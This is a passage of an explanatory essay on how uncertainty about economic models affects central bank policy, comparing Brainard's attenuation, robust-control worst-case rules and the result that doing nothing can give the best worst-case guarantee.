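| Inflation the bank allows | Loss if slope is 0.5 | Loss if slope is 1 | Loss if slope is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 50 | 36 |
| 8 | 80 | 68 | 66 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A low slope is always the worst case because the same fall in inflation then reduces output more, unless the bank leaves inflation at 10, where the slope doesn't matter. There is no opposing risk like the short-lived shocks in the persistence example, so the bank acts as though it knew the slope to be 0.5 and allows inflation of 8. This cuts the largest possible loss from 125 to 80 but raises the loss at the best-estimate slope from 50 to 68.

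Whether that counts as an aggressive response depends on which target one considers. The bank protects output more firmly than it would under certainty. Because a single choice has to serve both goals, it therefore removes only 2 of the 10 units of inflation, instead of the 5 it would remove under certainty. Someone who watched only inflation would call this attenuation.

The full model also includes people's expectations of future inflation, which Barlevy leaves out. Giannoni later concluded in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty* that uncertainty about parameters and shocks is likely to make the interest rate respond more strongly to both inflation and the output gap. A bank that responds more strongly can still be loose on one target, because the strength of a response measures how far the bank moves its interest rate for a given change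 in inflation, not how much inflation it ends up tolerating.

### Robust rules for the American economy

So many early papers found that robust control called for more aggressive action that some readers took this to be a general feature of the method. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) cites as an example Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who said in 2007 that concern about worst cases may amplify the best response to shocks. One of the early papers, *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002), had already tested how general the result was. It took one model of the American economy and changed the set of errors that the opponent could choose from.

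Rudebusch and Svensson estimated the model's two equations on quarterly data from after the Second World War. Inflation depends on inflation in the previous four quarters and on the output gap. The output gap depends on its level in the previous two quarters and on the interest rate minus inflation. The central bank tries to limit inflation, output gaps and abrupt changes in its interest rate. It sets the rate by a rule with two coefficients, one for average inflation over the past year and one for the output gap. In John Taylor's well-known version, these are 1.5 and 0.5.

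| Errors the central bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Shocks and model errors together, limited in average size | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Shocks and model errors together, limited in largest size | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Changing errors in all the model's coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in the effects of interest rates on output and output on inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

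If the bank has no doubt about its model, it raises its interest rate by 2.71 points when inflation rises by one point. When it fears any combination of bad shocks and modelling errors, it raises the rate by as much as 6.42 points. Onatski and Stock explain that the bank most wants to avoid an economy that is unstable when left alone and in which interest rates have almost no effect. Only a very forceful rule would help there. If the original model turns out to be nearly right, the same rule makes the economy more volatile than necessary.

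The figures in the last two rows are much closer to the ordinary rule. They come from a set in which only the model can be wrong, though its errors may change over time and need not be linear. Onatski and Stock find this set more convincing for monetary policy when it covers all the coefficients. They argue that mixing shocks with model errors makes the question less clear, because shocks alone can produce the worst case. With their preferred set, the response to inflation is about 18% stronger than under certainty, and the response to the output gap is about 46% stronger.

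When they restricted the opponent further, to errors that stay the same over time, most of the rule's aggressiveness disappeared. For the largest errors that any rule could withstand, the response to the output gap was about the same as under certainty, while the response to inflation was lower and fell towards one. (Below one, the interest rate rises by less than inflation, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and the model economy becomes unstable.) They also solved a simpler model analytically, in which only the effect of the output gap on inflation was uncertain. In that model, every rule that was best under certainty already withstood errors as large as any rule could.

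When Onatski and Stock added realistic errors to the measured inflation and output gap, the strongest rule in the table became only slightly gentler, with an inflation coefficient between 5.84 and 6.23. Economists had argued that a central bank should respond less to figures it can't trust. Onatski and Stock think the effect was small because measurement error hardly changes which model is worst, and the worst model determines the rule.

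### Vague doubts and specific doubts

Onatski and Stock's model leaves out forward-looking people, who might change the result because they react to the policy they expect. Giordani and Söderlind tried a model where firms and households form expectations and the central bank cannot commit to future policy. They gave the opponent enough freedom that a statistician with 150 observations would pick the wrong model 20% of the time. Planning for the worst case raised the central bank's response to a demand shock from 3.0 to 3.5, and to a cost shock from 1.9 to 2.4. The opponent typically made the shocks last longer, as it did in Ball's model. Giordani and Söderlind say the result is not general, and cite a counterexample in the book Hansen and Sargent were then writing.

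Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, like Sack and Rudebusch, wanted to explain why the Federal Reserve's actual policy was so mild. They estimated a forward-looking model on American data from 1972 to 1996 and compared doubt about the whole model with doubt about particular coefficients. Doubt about the whole model mostly made policy stronger. For a bank that cared mainly about inflation, it raised the long-run response to inflation from 16.7 to more than 21 under both of the worst-case criteria they tried. These figures are so large partly because the bank in their model places little weight on avoiding interest-rate changes. For a bank that cared mainly about output, the response to inflation also rose under both criteria, but the response to the output gap fell from 10.3 to 7.8 under one and rose to 21.9 under the other.

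Doubt about particular coefficients made policy much weaker. The bank that cared mainly about output would respond to inflation with a long-run coefficient of 6.6 if it trusted the model, and with one between 1.1 and 3.2 if it had such doubts. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen estimated the Federal Reserve's coefficient at 2.6. The closest match to the Fed's whole rule came from a bank that feared a one-time change in how strongly output depends on past output. They conclude that "the denser the fog of Knightian uncertainty, the greater the tendency for decisive action". Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is doubt to which nobody can attach probabilities.

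Their pattern agrees with Onatski and Stock's, but neither comparison isolates the effect of vagueness. In both papers, the bank that doubts everything minimizes its largest loss, while the bank that doubts particular coefficients generally looks for the rule that can withstand the largest errors before the economy becomes unstable. The researchers changed the goal because they had no practical way to compute the largest loss in most cases of the second kind. Some of the difference between the rules may therefore come from the change of goal.

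The weaker policy also did not have the smaller loss. If the original model was correct, the ordinary rule gave a loss of 3.8 and the rule that guarded against one-time changes in every coefficient gave 17.3. For the bank that cared mainly about output, the two aggressive rules gave losses of 5.0 and 6.6.

### The weight of slow-moving errors

In *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2003) estimated from data how wrong Rudebusch and Svensson's two equations could be, instead of assuming a set of errors. They concluded that earlier researchers had probably arrived at such aggressive rules by giving too much weight to uncertainty about the economy's slowest movements.

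This can happen because, in the inflation equation, a rise in output above the sustainable level permanently raises inflation unless the central bank reacts. The data show only roughly how large this lasting effect is, yet a small change in it greatly changes the loss. An opponent free to choose any error will therefore choose one that lets inflation rise slowly for years, so the central bank has to respond strongly to the first sign of rising inflation.

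Onatski and Williams then allowed only errors that affect fluctuations lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle. The robust rules became less aggressive, especially under the worst-case criterion. The change was much smaller under the expected-loss criterion, because errors that affect slower fluctuations had contributed little to the average loss.

They defend the restriction on the grounds that the two equations describe short-run fluctuations and cannot be used to answer questions about the long run, and that central banks mainly use interest rates to smooth the business cycle. This is a good reason to distrust the model's most aggressive rules, but a weaker reason for a central bank to stop worrying about slow errors, which could still cause large losses even if a two-equation model is the wrong tool for studying them.

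The results also depended on prior beliefs. When Onatski and Williams assumed little beforehand about the possible errors, averaging over them led to some attenuation, while in the worst case the economy could become unstable under any rule. When they assumed that instability was unlikely, averaging made policy slightly more aggressive than it would be with no doubt about the model, and the worst-case rule was close to the no-doubt policy.

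They also built an example in which a robust rule is fragile. They let the opponent's budget grow without limit and had the bank react with a delay of one or two quarters, which sharpened the result. The resulting rule guarded against shocks and errors of any kind, with coefficients of 3.10 on inflation and 1.41 on the output gap. Then they re-estimated the model with a few extra lags and looked at other coefficients that fitted the data almost as well. In one such version, an interest-rate rise initially has about five times its original effect on output, and most of that effect reverses in the next quarter. The "extremely robust" rule makes this economy unstable, even though the model's coefficients lie within a 20% confidence region around the estimates. A version of Taylor's much milder rule kept the economy stable throughout a 60% region.

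The robust rule failed because the opponent's budget did not depend on how forcefully the bank acted. But an error about the effect of interest rates does more damage when the rule moves them a lot, which is also why Brainard's policymaker holds back.

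## What decides whether uncertainty means less or more

Sargent and Giannoni departed from Brainard in two ways. They planned for the worst case, and they assumed uncertainty about the persistence of shocks or the trade-off between two goals instead of the instrument's effect. Either change could explain why they found a reason to do more. Barlevy separated the two by applying the worst-case criterion to Brainard's problem and the expected-loss criterion to Sargent's. He concluded that what the policymaker is uncertain about can matter as much as the criterion.

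### The worst case in Brainard's model

The central bank in the earlier example expects inflation to be 10 tenths of a point above target and estimates that each step in its interest rate lowers inflation by 2 tenths. If it were certain, it would take 5 steps. Now suppose it cannot put odds on its error, e, and knows only the lowest and highest possible values of e.

For any given number of steps, the largest miss comes at one end of this range. If one end is worse than the other, the bank can reduce the larger miss by taking slightly more or slightly fewer steps. As long as every effect in the range is positive, it does best when the two ends are equally bad, which happens at

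r = x / (k + (e_low + e_high)/2)

| Range of the error | Effect of one step | Worst-case action | Largest squared miss | Largest squared miss with 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| −1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 44.4 | 225 |
| −1.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 6.67 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| −3 to 3 | −1 to 5 | 0 | 100 | 225 |

If the error lies between −1 and 1, taking five steps gives the same loss at both ends of that range, so the bank takes five steps, as it would under certainty.

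If the error lies between −1 and 3, policy could be two and a half times as strong as the bank thinks. Five steps could then push inflation 15 below target, so the bank cuts its action to 3.33 steps. With a range of −1.5 to 0.5, the larger danger is that policy barely works, so the bank takes 6.67 steps.

The denominator in the formula is the midpoint of the range of possible effects. A worst-case bank therefore acts as if the effect were known to be that midpoint, and it departs from 5 steps only if its best estimate differs from the midpoint. Widening the range around the same midpoint makes no difference until the range includes zero. For Brainard's policymaker, however, a wider range is by itself a reason to do less.

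Barlevy considers where a lopsided range might come from. If the bank works out the range from past data, the range would be lopsided only if large effects were harder to detect than small ones, or the reverse. That could happen if the other shocks to inflation were skewed in one direction. If those shocks are symmetric, the range should be too, and a bank that plans for the worst case would respond as if it had no doubt. His statement that both criteria lead to attenuation in Brainard's setting therefore holds only for ranges that extend further on the strong side or include zero.

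### The jump to zero

When the error could be anything from −3 to 3, the bank doesn't know whether raising its interest rate lowers inflation or raises it. Inflation ends up more than 10 above target if the bank raises the rate and the effect is −1, or if it cuts the rate and the effect is 5. Doing nothing leaves inflation 10 above target, which is better than the worst case of any other action.

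Barlevy explains this with the imagined opponent from robust control. If the range of possible effects includes zero, the opponent can make the instrument ineffective, so no action can improve the worst case. If the range also includes negative effects, the opponent can make any action harmful. Chatelain and Ralf describe robust control as assuming a finite interval with a known sign, which excludes this case.

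The change to doing nothing is abrupt. Suppose the largest possible effect stays at 5 while the bank lowers its estimate of the smallest. The bank takes 3.33 steps when the smallest effect is 1, 3.92 when it is 0.1, and 3.99 when it is 0.01, so it does slightly more as it becomes more worried about a weak instrument. When the smallest effect is zero, every action between 0 and 4 steps has the same largest squared miss, 100. When it is −0.01, the best choice is to do nothing.

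Stopping lowers the bank's largest possible squared miss only from about 100.8, with four steps, to 100. But if the effect is really 2, as the bank estimates, four steps would have left a squared miss of only 4, while doing nothing leaves 100. Barlevy, who is otherwise sympathetic to robust control, says it has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" here. The expected-loss criterion produces no such jump. Under it, a bank that gave equal odds to effects of −1 and 5 would still take about 1.5 steps.

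### The average when persistence is in doubt

In Barlevy's persistence example, the policymaker chooses the share a of the previous disturbance to offset. When persistence ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, minimizing the worst-case loss gave an a of about 0.77, compared with 0.70 at the midpoint of the range. An alternative is to give the two ends equal odds and minimize the average loss.

The best response weights each end by the variance of the disturbances there, 1.33 at 0.5 and 5.26 at 0.9:

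a = (1.33 × 0.5 + 5.26 × 0.9) / (1.33 + 5.26) = 0.82

A policymaker who minimizes expected loss is therefore more aggressive than one who plans for the worst case. The worst-case policymaker stops at 0.77, where short-lived and persistent shocks at the two ends of the range produce equal losses. The expected-loss policymaker goes further, accepting a somewhat larger loss from short-lived shocks in exchange for a bigger reduction in the loss from persistent ones.

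| | Doubt about the instrument's effect (1 to 3) | Doubt about persistence (0.5 to 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent action | 5 steps | 0.70 |
| Expected loss, ends equally likely | 4 steps | 0.82 |
| Worst case | 5 steps | 0.77 |

With these centred ranges, doubt about the instrument does not increase the action under either criterion, and doubt about persistence does not reduce it. In both columns, the expected-loss criterion moves the action further from the certainty-equivalent action than the other criterion does.

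In Giannoni's trade-off, too, three criteria lead the bank to allow more inflation than it would under certainty. It allows inflation of 5 if it knows the slope is 1, and 8 if it plans for the worst slope between 0.5 and 1.5. If it gives slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 equal odds and minimizes its average loss, it allows about 6.9. Leonard Savage found the worst-case criterion too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed minimizing the largest regret, the extra loss compared with the best action had the truth been known. On that criterion the bank allows about 6.3.

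The effect of uncertainty also depends on the weights in the loss function. In *Robust Control Made Simple*, Svensson (2000) worked through an economy where inflation carries over from one period to the next at a rate γ and rises by α for each unit of the output gap. The central bank knows only ranges for α and γ, and holds output f units below its sustainable level for every unit of inflation. If it cares only about inflation, the f that minimizes its worst-case loss is the middle value of γ divided by the middle value of α, the same as if it knew those values were correct. If it cares enough about output, it plans for the most persistent inflation and the weakest effect of output on inflation, and chooses a larger f than it would under certainty.

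Suppose α lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and γ between 0.7 and 0.9. A bank that cares only about inflation sets f to 2, with or without the uncertainty. A bank that gives inflation and output equal weight sets f to about 0.48 if it is sure of the middle values and about 0.61 if it plans for the worst case. Because it dislikes moving output, its response is always too weak to risk overcorrecting. The remaining risk is that inflation persists, so it responds more strongly.

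### A test for the expected-loss criterion

*Increasing risk II* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1971) gives a general way to find out whether uncertainty should make a decision-maker who minimizes average loss do less or more. The method uses the marginal benefit of acting, which is how much the loss falls when the decision-maker does slightly more. This benefit depends on the unknown quantity, and at the best action its average is zero, since otherwise doing a little more or a little less would lower the average loss.

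An unknown can become more uncertain without its mean changing. Rothschild and Stiglitz illustrated this with a lottery ticket, where some of the prizes are replaced with further tickets worth the same on average. Jensen (2016) explains in *Distributional Comparative Statics* that such a spread raises the average of any convex function (one whose graph bends upwards), lowers the average of any concave function (one whose graph bends downwards), and leaves the average of a straight-line function unchanged.

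If the marginal benefit is concave in the unknown, a wider spread pushes its average below zero at the old best action, so the decision-maker should do less. If it is convex, the average rises above zero and the decision-maker should do more. If it is linear, the best action stays the same. This assumes that each extra unit of action is worth less than the one before, which is true of all the squared-loss problems here.

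In Brainard's model, write κ for the true effect of one step, k + e. The loss is (x − κr)², apart from the unrelated shocks, and the marginal benefit of raising r is

2κ(x − κr) = 2xκ − 2rκ²

The κ² term has a minus sign, so for any positive action the marginal benefit is concave in κ, and uncertainty means a smaller action. The average of κ² is k² + s², so the average marginal benefit is 2xk − 2r(k² + s²). Setting that to zero gives Brainard's formula, r = kx/(k² + s²).

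With the bank's numbers, the marginal benefit at five steps is zero if the effect is 2. If the effect is 1, the marginal benefit is 10, because inflation is still too high. If the effect is 3, it is −30, because inflation is already too low and each further step lowers it a lot further. The average of 10 and −30 is −10, so five steps are too many. At four steps the two figures are 12 and −12, which average zero.

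| What is unknown | Marginal benefit of acting | Shape | Effect of a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated shock, u | 2k(x + u − kr) | Straight line | None |
| Effect of the instrument, κ | 2κ(x − κr) | Concave | Less action |
| Persistence of shocks, ρ | 2(ρ − a)/(1 − ρ²) | Convex from 0.5 to 0.9 | Stronger response |
| Slope of the trade-off, λ | 2(10 − d) − 2d/λ² | Concave | Less reduction in inflation |

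In the last row, d is the amount by which the bank reduces inflation from 10.

Brainard's exception, where the shock and the effect move together, follows from the same test. Suppose that whenever a step turns out one tenth stronger than estimated, an unforeseen shock also pushes inflation up by b tenths. The marginal benefit then contains the term 2(b − r)e², so at the certainty-equivalent action of five steps, the marginal benefit is concave if b is below 5 and convex if b is above 5. When e has a variance of 1, b is the covariance between the effect and the shock. This threshold therefore matches the earlier example, where the best action began to exceed the certainty-equivalent one at a covariance of 5.

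If the marginal benefit curve is convex over part of the range and concave elsewhere, there is no general rule for whether uncertainty calls for a smaller or larger response. At a response of 0.7, for example, the marginal benefit is convex in persistence only when persistence is above about 0.28, so a policymaker who thought shocks might fade almost at once would have to calculate the averages.

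The condition that the mean stays the same can also decide the result. In the trade-off example, the bank's best estimate of the slope was 1. But its loss depends on 1/λ², the cost of reducing inflation, and the marginal benefit is a straight line in that quantity. If the bank's estimate of the cost were right on average, a wider spread would change nothing and it would allow inflation of 5. A spread in the slope makes it more cautious about reducing inflation because the average cost rises even though the average slope does not. Before applying the test, a decision-maker therefore has to know which quantity its best estimate refers to. (The unknown need not be a fact about the economy, and could be a weight in the loss function.)

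### Where the list of possibilities ends

The test requires probabilities. A worst-case planner doesn't need them, but its results can depend heavily on where its list of possibilities ends. Svensson points out that the worst model in his example lies on the boundary of the set he allowed. Economists have recommended robust control as a method that needs fewer prior assumptions, but if the boundary determines the policy, the assumptions used to set it are crucial. The jump to zero is an extreme case. The planner takes four steps if the smallest effect on the list is 0.01 and none if it is −0.01, although no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two.

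One reply is to use the data to set the boundary, by excluding models that a statistician could easily reject. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it still treats one value as possible and an almost identical one as impossible. Hansen and Sargent's penalty on the opponent avoids a sharp boundary, though somebody still has to set the penalty's size. Montiel Olea and colleagues give the policymaker a noisy estimate of each effect instead of a fixed range.

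The data may also provide no boundary. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to measure the relationship between inflation and economic activity that central banks rely on. It cites a study that found no upper limit to a cautious confidence interval for how slowly firms change their prices, a key parameter in that relationship.

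Svensson's other objection is that the models on the boundary would dominate the decision, even though someone who assigned probabilities to them might consider them very unlikely.

Barlevy examines this with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile straight into a forest from a long straight road, takes a nap, and wakes up not knowing which way the road is. The hiker can find the road within 7.28 miles by walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point. The path with the shortest worst case, which John Isbell found a year later, takes at most 6.40 miles. But if every direction is equally likely, other paths are shorter on average. They cover more possible positions of the road early, but the walk is very long if the road is in the last place the hiker looks.

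Isbell's path therefore guards against guessing wrong at every turn, which sounds improbable. Barlevy replies that calling it improbable requires knowing the odds, and the hiker is assumed not to know them. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case is usually close to the best policy in similar cases too, and that even a policy with a low average loss does badly in some situations.

This answer works well for the hiker, whose possible roads all follow from the geometry, but less well for a central bank. A bank with a best estimate of 2 and a standard error has some information about the odds, but a worst-case rule uses it only to set limits on the list of possible values.

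### Is the worst-case criterion irrational?

Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects to the minimax criterion itself. Minimax can violate the sure-thing principle, which is that someone who would prefer an action if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer it without knowing. Violating the principle can leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

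Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and somebody will draw one. You own a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is red. In the worst case there are no red balls and the ticket is worthless, so you sell it for $1. The next day you receive a ticket that pays $10 if the same ball is black, and you sell it for $1 for the same reason. You have given up a certain $10 for $2. A worst-case planner who considered both tickets together would have kept them. The loss comes from applying the worst-case criterion to each choice separately, which is the situation Sims describes.

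Defenders of the criterion appeal to an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. People choose between betting on this urn and betting on another known to contain 50 balls of each colour. Many prefer the known urn whichever colour wins. No set of odds can explain this, since red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Later experiments with real subjects confirmed the pattern, which economists call the Ellsberg paradox. Barlevy argues that if people are uncomfortable inventing odds they do not know, an adviser who respects their preferences cannot simply tell them to invent some.

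Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that such choices can be coherent. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the person behaves as though planning for the worst case, choosing the action whose highest expected loss across a set of probability distributions is smallest. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone should have those preferences, and the set of distributions comes from the person's own choices, not from a statistician's list of models that fit the data. The paradox also has other explanations, as Barlevy acknowledges.

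Sims answers that explaining how people behave does not make the behaviour advisable. He thinks most policymakers would change their minds if somebody showed them the consequences, and that a central bank should accept fewer shortcuts than a consumer choosing a washing machine. Charles Manski, an economist who studies decisions with unknown probabilities, takes neither side. In a passage Barlevy quotes, he calls the appeal of the worst-case rule "a personal rather than normative matter".

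A decision-maker might also move between criteria as evidence accumulates. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that fears the true model is missing from its list. The fear fades when one of the listed models explains past observations well. In the long run, the agent may minimize expected loss, plan for the worst case or behave as in robust control, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models.

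Sims does think worst-case calculations are useful for working out what beliefs would justify the robust action, so that we can judge whether those beliefs are reasonable. In the examples above, the persistence response of 0.77 would have the lowest average loss for a policymaker who thought there was a one-in-three chance that persistence was 0.9 rather than 0.5, which is easy to accept. Taking five steps when the effect is either 1 or 3 would be best for a bank that thought the weak effect was three times as likely as the strong one, but its average estimate would then be 1.5, and it had said 2. Doing nothing is best on average only if the bank expects its instrument to have no effect, which is hard to reconcile with any estimate that led it to consider using the instrument.

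Sims also worried that the early papers were robust to the wrong things. They allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but assumed that steady inflation has no lasting effect on output, or that extra output is as bad as lost output. They also ignored the possibility of interest rates falling to zero and leaving the central bank unable to stop a fall in prices. He published this criticism in 2001, seven years before the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero.

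## When doing nothing gives the best guarantee

Robust control starts from a list of possible models, but a central bank usually also has estimates of what its instruments do and can base its action on them. Montiel Olea and colleagues compared how different ways of using such estimates perform in the worst case, and found that a bank with more than one target gets the best guarantee by ignoring its estimates and doing nothing. They still advise policymakers to act, using the rule that Fisher derived and Brainard popularized.

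A rule here is a formula that turns estimates into an action. How well it works depends on the instrument's true effect and on which sample of data the bank happens to have, since a different sample would have produced a different estimate. For each possible true effect, Montiel Olea and colleagues average the loss over all the estimates the bank might have received. They then look for the true effect at which this average is highest. The method therefore uses probabilities for the noise in the estimates but not for the true effect. In most of the analysis, the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a known variance.

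### Three rules for one target

Suppose an outcome is one unit away from its target. The bank estimates that each unit of its instrument has an effect of X, and the variance of that estimate is σ². It could follow any of three rules:

plug-in rule: 1/X

do-nothing rule: 0

damped rule: X/(X² + σ²)

The plug-in rule treats the estimate as exact. The damped rule is Brainard's formula with X in place of the average effect, and it minimizes expected loss for a bank that had no view about the effect before it saw the data. In the earlier interest-rate example, inflation was 10 tenths of a point too high and the standard deviation was 1, so the rules give these numbers of quarter-point steps:

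| Estimated effect of one step | Plug-in rule | Do-nothing rule | Damped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| −0.1 | −100 | 0 | −0.99 |

Estimates of 0.1 and −0.1 reflect almost the same evidence, yet under the plug-in rule the bank would raise its interest rate by 25 percentage points for one and cut it by 25 for the other. Under the damped rule, the bank never moves the rate more than five steps.

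The plug-in rule's average loss is infinite for every true effect except zero, because estimates close to zero, though they may be rare, produce extremely large losses. No real central bank would move its rate by 25 points on such evidence, and a cap on the instrument would make the average finite. But the rule also does worse than doing nothing when the estimate is less than half the true effect, because the bank overshoots too far, or when the estimate has the wrong sign, because the bank moves in the wrong direction. When the true effect is as large as the standard deviation of the estimate, this happens 30.9% of the time. The damped rule is worse than doing nothing only when the sign is wrong, which happens 15.9% of the time.

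Doing nothing always gives a loss of 1. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because the instrument may have no effect. The statistician Mark Berliner proved in 1983 that the damped rule's average loss is never above 1, so it gives the same guarantee. With one target, a bank can therefore use its estimates without weakening its worst-case guarantee.

### An instrument that helps one target and harms another

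Now suppose inflation and unemployment are both one point too high, and the bank cares about them equally. Doing nothing gives a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose also that each unit of the interest rate lowers inflation by θ and raises unemployment by exactly the same amount. If the bank moves the rate by a units, the loss is

(1 − aθ)² + (1 + aθ)² = 2 + 2a²θ²

Moving the rate in either direction increases the loss, so a bank that knew the true effects would leave it alone. If θ is 0.5, for example, raising the rate by one unit leaves inflation 0.5 too high and unemployment 1.5 too high, for a loss of 2.5. Cutting it by one unit leaves inflation 1.5 too high and unemployment 0.5 too high, for the same loss.

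But the bank has only noisy estimates. In one sample, a higher rate may appear to lower inflation by 0.6 and raise unemployment by 0.4, and in another the reverse. A bank that responds to its estimates will raise the rate after the first sample and cut it after the second, and both moves add to the loss. Every rule that ever responds to the data therefore has an average loss above 2 when the true effects cancel. Doing nothing has a loss of 2 whatever the true effects are, so it is the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

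This can't happen with one target. An instrument that is useless for a single target has no effect on it, so using the instrument does no harm in this model. With two targets, an instrument can have large effects but no net benefit.

The theorem needs few assumptions. Every estimate must be possible whatever the true effects are, and, for a bank with one instrument, at least one pair of nonzero effects that the bank cannot rule out must cancel exactly. Even a bank that cares only about inflation may have several targets, because inflation this year and inflation in three years count separately. To avoid the result, a bank would need to know enough about its instrument to rule out effects that cancel exactly or nearly.

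### Regret with more than one instrument

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with at least two targets and at least two instruments, doing nothing is also the only rule that minimizes the largest regret. This holds even though regret, unlike loss, penalizes missed opportunities. A bank that does nothing has no regret when the effects cancel exactly, because even a fully informed bank would do nothing. Its regret is highest when it could have hit both targets.

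Suppose the bank can also sell bonds. Raising the interest rate by one unit lowers inflation by 1 and raises unemployment by 1, while selling one unit of bonds lowers inflation by 1.01 and raises unemployment by 0.99. A bank that knew these figures could sell 100 units of bonds and cut the interest rate by 100 units. Inflation and unemployment would both fall by one point, and the loss would be zero. If the figures for bond sales were 0.99 and 1.01 instead, the same action would raise both by one point, for a loss of 8.

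Ordinary estimates cannot distinguish these two cases. A bank that avoids the extreme action has a regret of about 2 in the first case, and if it responds to its estimates with a smaller action, the noise in those estimates adds to the regret. A bank that always does nothing has a regret of at most 2. This argument fails when the bank has only one instrument, because when that instrument's effects nearly cancel, even a fully informed bank has little to gain from using it.

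The result depends on comparing the bank with an informed rival that would make huge, opposite moves in two instruments. If the rival were limited to moves that a real central bank might make, the missed opportunity in this example would be much smaller.

### What counts as doing nothing

In these theorems, an action of zero means keeping the status quo, and somebody has to specify what that is. For the central bank, it is the course of interest rates that people already expect, which may include several rate changes. Montiel Olea and colleagues also discuss a tax on a good that some households consume too much of and others too little, where doing nothing means keeping the current tax. Somebody would also have to specify the status quo for an AI system.

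The status quo is special in the model because its outcome does not depend on the instrument's uncertain effects. The theorems may not apply if the bank forecasts the outcome of the status quo with the same doubtful model it uses to estimate those effects.

The guarantee may also be poor, since doing nothing at the dam would leave the whole shortage in place. If the status quo is worse, doing nothing guarantees a larger loss, but no other available option guarantees a smaller one.

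### What the damped rule risks and gains

For two targets that are each one unit off, let X₁ and X₂ be the estimated effects of the instrument, with independent errors of variance σ². The damped rule is then

a = (X₁ + X₂)/(X₁² + X₂² + 2σ²)

The plug-in rule is the same formula without the 2σ² term. If both estimates are 2 and σ is 1, the plug-in action is 0.5 and the damped action is 0.4.

When the true effects cancel, the damped rule does slightly worse than doing nothing. The loss is largest when the effects are of intermediate strength relative to the noise. If they are strong, the estimates show that they cancel and the bank hardly moves. If they are weak, the bank may move in response to noise, but its moves do little harm.

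| Setting | Largest extra average loss compared with doing nothing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument, two targets, equal and independent normal noise | 8.7% | Exact formula |
| One instrument, two or more targets, any normal noise | 10.4% | Partial proof and numerical search |
| One instrument, any symmetric noise | 16.9% | Proof |
| One instrument, any noise | 45.7% | Proof |
| Two instruments, any noise | 86.6% | Proof |

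Montiel Olea and colleagues got the 10.4% figure by reducing the problem to a function of six variables and searching for its maximum from a million starting points. With equal and independent noise, the largest extra loss falls as the number of targets grows, to roughly 0.3% for 40 targets. The case for damping is weaker with several instruments. With two instruments, the bound is much higher, though the true maximum may be lower. Berliner showed that the plug-in rule is better than the damped one when there is a single target and at least five instruments.

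The gain has no such limit. If the instrument moves both outcomes equally towards their targets, the damped rule's loss approaches zero as the evidence gets stronger, while the loss from doing nothing stays at 2.

Under the rule with the best guarantee, a bank ignores even strong evidence that its instrument would help both targets, although such evidence is a good reason to use the instrument. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, points out that such guarantees describe a procedure before the data arrive, not the recommendation from a particular sample. The worst cases behind them are also often implausible. He suggests, as one remedy, considering only the worst cases that remain possible after seeing the data. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*,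 take a related approach to choices among a few options. They use the data to learn what they can about the payoffs and plan for the worst case only over what the data cannot settle.

### Forty targets and one interest rate

Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the three rules to American monetary policy, following an earlier study by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. The central bank aims to keep inflation and unemployment close to their long-run levels in each of 20 quarters, which makes 40 targets. Its only instrument is a one-time change in its interest rate. The researchers calculated the best change for each of 90 dates between 1980 and 2022, treating each decision separately.

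The damped action was 0.706 times the plug-in action at every date. With a single target, this much damping would correspond to a t-statistic of about 1.5. The reduction is larger than the one Williams found for the interest rate. Even so, the damped rule implied a clear change in the interest rate on most dates.

They needed to know the true effects to test whether damping would have helped, so they fitted a model to the American data, treated its effects as the truth, and generated 10,000 artificial samples from it. For each sample they estimated the effects again, applied the rules and calculated the losses.

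In a typical sample, damping made almost no difference, and the damped rule had the smaller loss in 49.8% of samples. But damping reduced the average loss by an amount equal to 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. This reduction is equivalent to avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points that lasts for five years.

Damping's benefit comes from rare samples in which the estimated effects are small and the plug-in rule prescribes an enormous change in the interest rate. In the worst 1% of cases, the plug-in rule's extra loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. Because these cases are rare, somebody who watched only a few decisions might conclude that damping was useless. A real committee would probably reject the most extreme recommendations anyway, so it would already have some of this protection. However, the plug-in rule was also more likely than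 the damped rule, often twice as likely, to leave the economy worse off than doing nothing would.

### Estimates that may be slightly biased

So far the estimates have been noisy but right on average. Suppose now that they may be biased, or systematically too high or too low. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if any bias is possible, however small, doing nothing is again the only rule with the best guarantee, even with one target.

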